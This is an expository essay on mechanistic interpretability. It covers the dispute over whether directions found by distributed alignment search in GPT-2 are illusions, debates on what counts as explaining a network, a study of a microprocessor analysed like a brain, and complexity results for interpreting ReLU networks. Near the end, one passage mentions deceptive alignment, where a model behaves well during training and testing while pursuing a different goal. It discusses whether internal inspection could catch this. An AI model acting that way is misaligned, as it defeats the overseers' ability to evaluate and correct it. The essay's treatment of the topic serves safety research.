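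Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. In their view, the patch opens a pathway that the network does not normally use. Someone who saw only the patch's effect would conclude that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0). This illusion comes from an intervention, which many researchers regard as a stronger test than reading a unit's top sentences, the method that produced the BERT illusion.

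They expect the same thing in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on the output. The feature passing through the residual stream also enters the MLP and causes variation in those dimensions. The MLP's output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction will produce the signal that the later component responds to. DAS can combine a direction that varies with the feature and one that produces the signal, whether or not the MLP has learned anything about the feature.

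### Name order and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small when it completes a sentence with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little to the task.

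They used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the same two names in the opposite order, and was meant to make the model choose the repeated name. The main measure was the percentage by which the patch reduced the correct name's logit lead. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average. The test sentences used new names, objects and places and a new template.

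| What they patched | Reduction in the lead (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction, unread part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction, unread part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the lead, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. To find the source of the effect, the researchers split the direction into a part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and a remainder. Most of the effect disappeared when they patched along the remainder alone. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in a similar test. Later components together read every direction of the residual stream, so this test removed the part that the three heads doing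 most of the name copying do not read. The researchers accept the residual-stream direction as genuine, partly because the heads known to write the signal were the only ones whose output along that direction depended on the name order.

The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, and trained a new direction. This new direction had an even larger effect than the original. So whether such a direction exists seems to depend on where the layer is in the network, not on what the layer has learned.

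The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along MLP directions trained with DAS often changed the model's answer from one fact to the other. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the unread part of each direction or patched the whole MLP activation instead.

They connected this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely reproduce ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. Without the unread part of that direction, every score was below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer. This suggests that the edit can create a new pathway, which would explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

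### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, begin by applying the removal test to h₃. The six-weight network's output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so a step along (0, −1, 2) doesn't change it. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is therefore the sum of an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect remains, so the test would reject h₃, even though both sides accept it as genuine.

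That figure depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of one. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length one before patching. The next table gives results for both directions, with and without this rescaling.

| Original direction | Effect left without rescaling (%) | Effect left with rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), accepted | 20 | 100 |
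| (1, 1, 0), disputed | 40 | 100 |

The calculation shows that rescaling removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it makes the problem worse. But the disputed direction now passes too, so the test can't distinguish the two directions. The output depends on one combination of the hidden values, so both directions leave the same remainder, a multiple of (0, 2, 1). GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so different directions can leave different remainders there and the test can tell them apart.

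Their more general argument does not depend on the 20 percent. Activations vary with the input along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and nothing prevents these from overlapping with directions that later layers do not use. A genuine representation can therefore have a large component that later layers do not use. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in layer 8 will be common, but call them "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

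They also defend the search for distributed representations, concepts spread over many neurons, which patching one neuron at a time will miss. Using DAS, Geiger and others had found a small network that carried out a symbolic computation exactly, but only along directions that combined neurons. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues had no success switching the name order by intervening on any single head in layer 8. The success rate was less than 20 percent when they intervened on the two most important heads together, and about 48 percent when they intervened on the layer's full attention output.

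Calling the MLP direction an illusion because the whole MLP has no effect therefore assumes that the MLP is the right unit of analysis. The six-weight network shows how the interpretation of a patch depends on the choice of units. If one describes its hidden activation by the directions (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and h₃, the network computes x − x + x, with two positive copies of the input and one negative copy. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes one of the positive copies. Patching the whole hidden activation changes all three copies, and two of the changes cancel.

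### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets about 92 percent right, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They warn that a large percentage reduction in the lead can reflect an unimportant change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead shrinks by half.

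GPT-2's lead was usually much larger than in this example, with average odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7 percent reduction would lower those odds to about 6.5 to 1, a large loss of confidence even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the signal, so one component can rarely switch the answer by itself.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS therefore only had to fit an algorithm that always returns the other prompt's answer, and success at that explains very little about how the model recalls facts. The objection does not apply to their results on ROME, because they derived those directions from ROME's edits rather than training them with DAS.

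### Where the two sides differ

The two teams largely agree about GPT-2, and both conclude that the MLP in layer 8 has little to do with name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, intervening on the residual stream switched about 70 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for the MLP.

The two groups disagree about what a successful patch would show if the effect were strong. Makelov and colleagues hold that an explanation must describe what the network does without intervention, so a pathway that only a patch can activate explains nothing about normal operation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such a pathway as "evidence of latent causal structure".

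Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel. They think such signals are unlikely because they would have to cancel almost exactly in very many layers. The experiment with random weights is their best evidence, because any cancelling signals in a random MLP are there by accident.

Knowing the matrices exactly does not settle the dispute. In the six-weight network, the weights determine the result of every possible patch, and neither side disputes the results. But the same weights fit both the description in which h₃ carries x and the one in which the network computes x − x + x. The original paper's appendix gives coordinates in which (1, 1, 0) takes the role of h₃. In those coordinates, h₃ is a mixture of a direction that does not affect the output and one along which the activations never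 vary.

Requiring a patch to produce a state that the network normally reaches doesn't help either, because it would rule out patching h₃ as well as the disputed patch. Inputs produce only hidden vectors of the form (x, 0, x), whereas the disputed patch produces (3, 2, 1) and patching h₃ produces (1, 0, 5). To prefer h₃, one needs a reason to treat the three hidden units as the network's natural parts. For real transformers, Makelov and colleagues point to evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so explanations that mix their activations are likely to be less simple. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on studies of many networks rather than on the matrices of a single network.

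### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Makelov and colleagues recommended patching the residual stream and checking results by other means. Some later work follows this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream and chooses subspaces that depend little on one another instead of those with the largest effect on the output.

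Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others, combined, move the output the opposite way. In the six-weight network the sum is exact, and the three directions behind x − x + x contribute 1, −1 and 1 times the whole effect. The direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) has 2.1 times the whole effect. Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives an output of about 9.3, compared with 5 in the other run. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such directions.

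In six language models with up to a billion parameters, patching along DAS directions had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess effect disappeared, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

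The comparison does not identify illusions, though. In the six-weight network, patching along (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so the comparison reveals no problem. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that their method measures how much of an effect the network itself produces, and that whether to call the rest an illusion is a question of interpretation.

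### Rules that the model does not follow

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, make a case against such directions that does not depend on unread dimensions. In their example, one direction in a language model separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A learned alignment can link the two, so that copying information from a sentence about a woman makes the model prefer a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The researchers trained an alignment on Pythia-1b for the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, and it worked on new sentences, although the model does not follow that rule. They used a slightly more flexible form of DAS. The standard form had a weaker effect, but they prove that it can also find such features under stricter conditions.

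Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but the researchers' other example is more plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might compute whether to carry a one. Using the same method, they found a two-dimensional subspace that controlled the carry. When they removed it, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly seems to need it for addition. They caution that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a part that has been removed.

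Sutter and colleagues treat the directions that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of this problem. Their argument allows a genuine representation to include unread dimensions, so the main objection from Wu and colleagues does not apply to it. It shows that high intervention accuracy is too weak a test, because a rule can pass it even when the model plainly does not follow that rule. But their definition requires the two linked directions to be causally unrelated, a condition they leave partly informal. This condition is easy to judge for gender and verb number, because the model's ordinary output contradicts the rule. It is harder to judge for the carried digit, because the model gives the same correct sums whether or not it represents the carry in the proposed way.

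## Whether a complete set of equations is an explanation

In the dispute over patching, both sides knew all six weights of the example network and still disagreed about what it computes. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because people want different things from an explanation. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises the question of what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers already know every connection, the dynamics of every neuron and its full training history.

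### Three kinds of transparency

Papers often call a model interpretable without saying in what sense. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three kinds of transparency that such a claim might refer to:

- Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks come with no such guarantee.
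- Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Simulatability means that a person could work through the whole model, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time.

A model can have one of these without the others. Nobody could work through a linear model with a million inputs, although its training is well understood. Anyone can work through the network with three features and two hidden units, but each of its hidden units mixes several features. Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

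Even a parameter with a readable label can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Mechanism-level transparency guarantees none of the three. It gives a person every step of the calculation, but a network with 100 million weights needs roughly 100 million multiplications per token. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about three years to process a single token.

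### What a derivation explains

CRATE's designers hold that a derivation explains a network because it gives each layer a purpose. A CRATE attention layer is supposed to compress the tokens, and researchers can measure whether it does, whereas an ordinary attention layer has a formula but no stated goal to check it against.

This is a claim to what Lipton calls decomposability, but it holds better for the calculations than for the parameters. The derivation shows that a matrix describes a subspace, but not what the tokens in that subspace have in common.

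The main objection is that a derivation applies equally to every network with the same layers. A CRATE model trained on photographs and one trained on text share most of their derivation, so the shared part can't explain what each learned. The measurements of CRATE's attention showed that a trained layer may not even serve its stated purpose.

A derivation is more useful for understanding how a network is designed and trained, which Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, consider the best kind of understanding available for now. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. Someone who had only the trained weights, and didn't know how training works, could do little with them beyond the original task.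 A derivation can similarly help an engineer redesign a layer, but a user couldn't predict from it which photographs the network will misclassify.

### Parameters as a compiled program

In the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues argue that understanding a network requires interpreting its activations, even if its parameters describe it completely. They compare the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the program's variables. A parameter makes sense only to someone who knows what the activations it connects represent, just as a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables represent.

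*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note by Olah published the same day in June 2022, develops the analogy. "y = x + 5" is meaningless until the reader knows what x and y are. People who reverse-engineer software have to work out where one variable ends and the next begins in a block of memory. Interpretability researchers similarly have to divide a layer's activations into features. They can then read each parameter separately, as a connection between two features.

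The analogy also gives a reason to look inside a network instead of only testing it. An input made of 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. A program's code describes what happens on all of them in a fixed number of lines, and a network's parameters do the same with a fixed number of values. Olah and Elhage's team both make an exception for transformers that have only attention layers, because researchers can rewrite those as direct connections between tokens without identifying the variables.

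The weak point is the assumption that a network has variables to find. A programmer chose the variables in a compiled program, but nobody wrote source code for a trained network. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object that nobody has shown that AI models reason through specific processes that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

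The evidence so far is mixed. The quote-type signal in the weight-sparse Python model behaves much like a variable, with the same meaning inside and outside its task, but many autoencoder features do not.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Even when a system does have variables, researchers may fail to find them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its roughly 3,500 switching transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip exactly, record every transistor and change any of them. They ran the first ten seconds of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

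Engineering students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce anything like this explanation.

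| Method | What it found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They perform general functions, not parts of a game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors that responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
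| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in one game |
| Summarising all activity with six signals | Signals that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | They revealed little about how the chip processes information |

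Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game got far enough to draw its first frame. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many weren't necessary for any of them. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called the 186 transistors in the table "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Ablation in a neural network can mislead researchers in the same way.

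Engineers can already explain the chip, so the study shows only that complete data and unlimited experiments were not enough for these methods to find that explanation. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if the chip had run code that repeated a single operation, or if they had known to look for adders.

Researchers who study circuits in neural networks often follow the first suggestion by choosing narrow tasks, such as closing a string. They also use more precise interventions than switching a part off and checking whether the whole system still starts. The study is therefore a weaker argument against current circuit research than against the methods it tested. But it supports Olah's point about variables, because the accepted explanation of the chip depends on knowing what registers and instructions are.

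### Understanding as compression

A trained network might have variables but too many rules for anyone to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording argue that meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description, and that some trained networks may not have one.

They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A player who follows three rules can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, which has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games even counting only reasonably likely ones, with 800 moves and 100 options for each. The rules of good play also seem to have a long tail, so the rules left out of any short list would still improve play considerably. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity.

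The same problem arises with networks that recognise objects or use language, because much of what they learn consists of separate facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts do not follow from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording note that researchers had trouble compressing networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions.

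Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about current models, whose weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture such a model's behaviour, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description to replace a whole model, but a shorter description can still explain how a network uses the information it stores without listing all of it. A telephone directory is hard to compress, yet one sentence explains how to find a number in it. Olah doesn't expect short explanations either. People eventually understand compiled operating systems despite their size, and Olah expects neural networks to be at least as difficult to understand.

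Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that compression loses rare cases, which are often where the risks are. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2 supports their point, because it matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but few of its mistakes.

Some networks become simpler as they learn. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity typically falls with grokking, the delayed success seen in modular addition. But modular addition has a one-line rule for the network to find, so we can infer little from this case about Go or balloons.

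Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They propose a demanding test for it: people should be able to use it to write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training a network. The description of the string-closing circuit arguably passes this test for its own small task, because a person could set a dozen nodes by hand to do the same thing. No comparable description exists for a whole language model.

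### Hard questions about fully known networks

Lillicrap and Kording also suggest looking for a proof that some networks are impossible to understand. Complexity theory offers more limited proofs, which show that certain questions about a network are hard to answer even for someone who has every weight.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied networks with ReLU hidden layers, inputs made of zeros and ones, and a single yes-or-no output. One of their theorems concerns the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as the fewest corrections that would get a rejected application accepted. It states that the following problem is NP-complete:

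*Given such a network with rational weights, an input x and a whole number k, decide whether some input y differs from x in at most k positions and receives the opposite output.*

Anyone can check a proposed y quickly by running the network on it. But unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no method can solve every case of this problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network and input.

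The proof turns a known hard problem, called vertex cover, into a question about a network. Suppose a town wants to post guards at street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or both. Let xᵢ be 1 if corner *i* has a guard and 0 otherwise. One way to build the network is to give it a hidden neuron for each street, where a street between corners *i* and *j* gets

ReLU(1 − xᵢ − xⱼ).

This neuron is 1 if the street is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. The network outputs 1 ("yes") if all the hidden neurons are 0, and otherwise outputs 0. For three corners joined by three streets, it behaves as follows:

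| Guards at | Street 1–2 | Street 1–3 | Street 2–3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corners 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With no guards at the start, flipping the output takes two changes, so the town needs two guards. A fast method for finding the smallest change that flips any network's output would therefore also find the fewest guards for any town.

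Every neuron in this network has an exact meaning, and one sentence predicts the network's output on any input: it outputs "yes" when every street is guarded. This makes the network easy to explain, but the question about the smallest change can still be hard to answer for a large town. So the fact that some questions about a network are hard to answer doesn't show that we lack an explanation of it.

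Barceló and colleagues compared several such questions across types of model. In the table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means that none exists unless P = NP.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most *k* changes flip the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular input values guarantee the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
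| Would some set of at most *k* of the input's values guarantee the output? | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| With some input values fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Every question in the table is hard for neural networks, but decision trees and linear models each have a hard question too. Which model counts as more interpretable therefore depends on what one wants to know, as with Lipton's kinds of transparency.

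*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, also applies complexity theory to the search for circuits. It is cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding circuits with provable guarantees.

These hardness results may not apply to the networks people train. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network, including ones built to encode difficult puzzles, but a method could still be fast on networks produced by ordinary training. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

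Even the guard problem is manageable when the number of guards, *k*, is small. A known method takes time proportional to 2ᵏ multiplied by the size of the map, so checking whether ten guards are enough takes about a thousand times as long as reading the map.

Known structure can help even more. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that it is hard in general to check whether one input to a logic circuit can be dropped without changing any decision. Yet Simas answered the same kind of question exactly for a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. The tree reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Instead of trying them all, Simas compared the tree's leaves, each of which gives one prediction for a whole range of inputs. If inputs that reach two leaves with different predictions can match on every block that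 is kept, dropping the other blocks would change some decision.

On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but the tree needed 15 to do so on all possible inputs. The model's structure made it possible to check inputs that the test images had missed. Compact proofs for small transformers save work in a similar way. In a trained network, however, researchers first have to find the structure and show that it is there, and the theorems don't establish how hard that will be.

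### Studying the whole instead of the parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather not start with a model's parts, because they see AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and produce properties that no small group of components has. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Models also tend to keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which they take as evidence that we can learn less from individual components than from how those components are organised.

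They also point to the results of research on networks' parts. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline in a test of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving autoencoders a lower priority.

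As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. This approach still looks inside the network, but at a higher level than neurons or circuits.

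That distinction matters for safety. Barez and colleagues warn that measures based only on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. A method that examines a model's internal patterns might detect such deception, but the doubts raised in the patching dispute about learned directions also apply to those patterns.

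The comparison with weather and gases has limits too. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording point out that each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from the animal's whole life. Training likewise gives each weight in a network its own value, so averaging many weights may discard what matters. Averages can also mislead, as they did with the microprocessor, where averaging over regions produced convincing rhythms that were little help in understanding the computation.

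Edge cases are as much a problem for high-level descriptions as for circuits. Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because they rarely affect tomorrow's rain, but a single unusual phrase may completely change a language model's answer. Anyone who leaves out details needs some assurance that they won't affect the result.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting renormalisation, which physicists use to simplify a system step by step while preserving its large-scale behaviour, to neural networks. They want to describe a network at several levels of detail, with a limit at each level on how much the omitted details could change the result. For example, a larger autoencoder may split one feature for scientists into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and a good theory would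 indicate when the broader feature is enough. Physicists can usually order details by distance or energy, but neural networks have no such obvious scale, and finding one is part of the proposed research.
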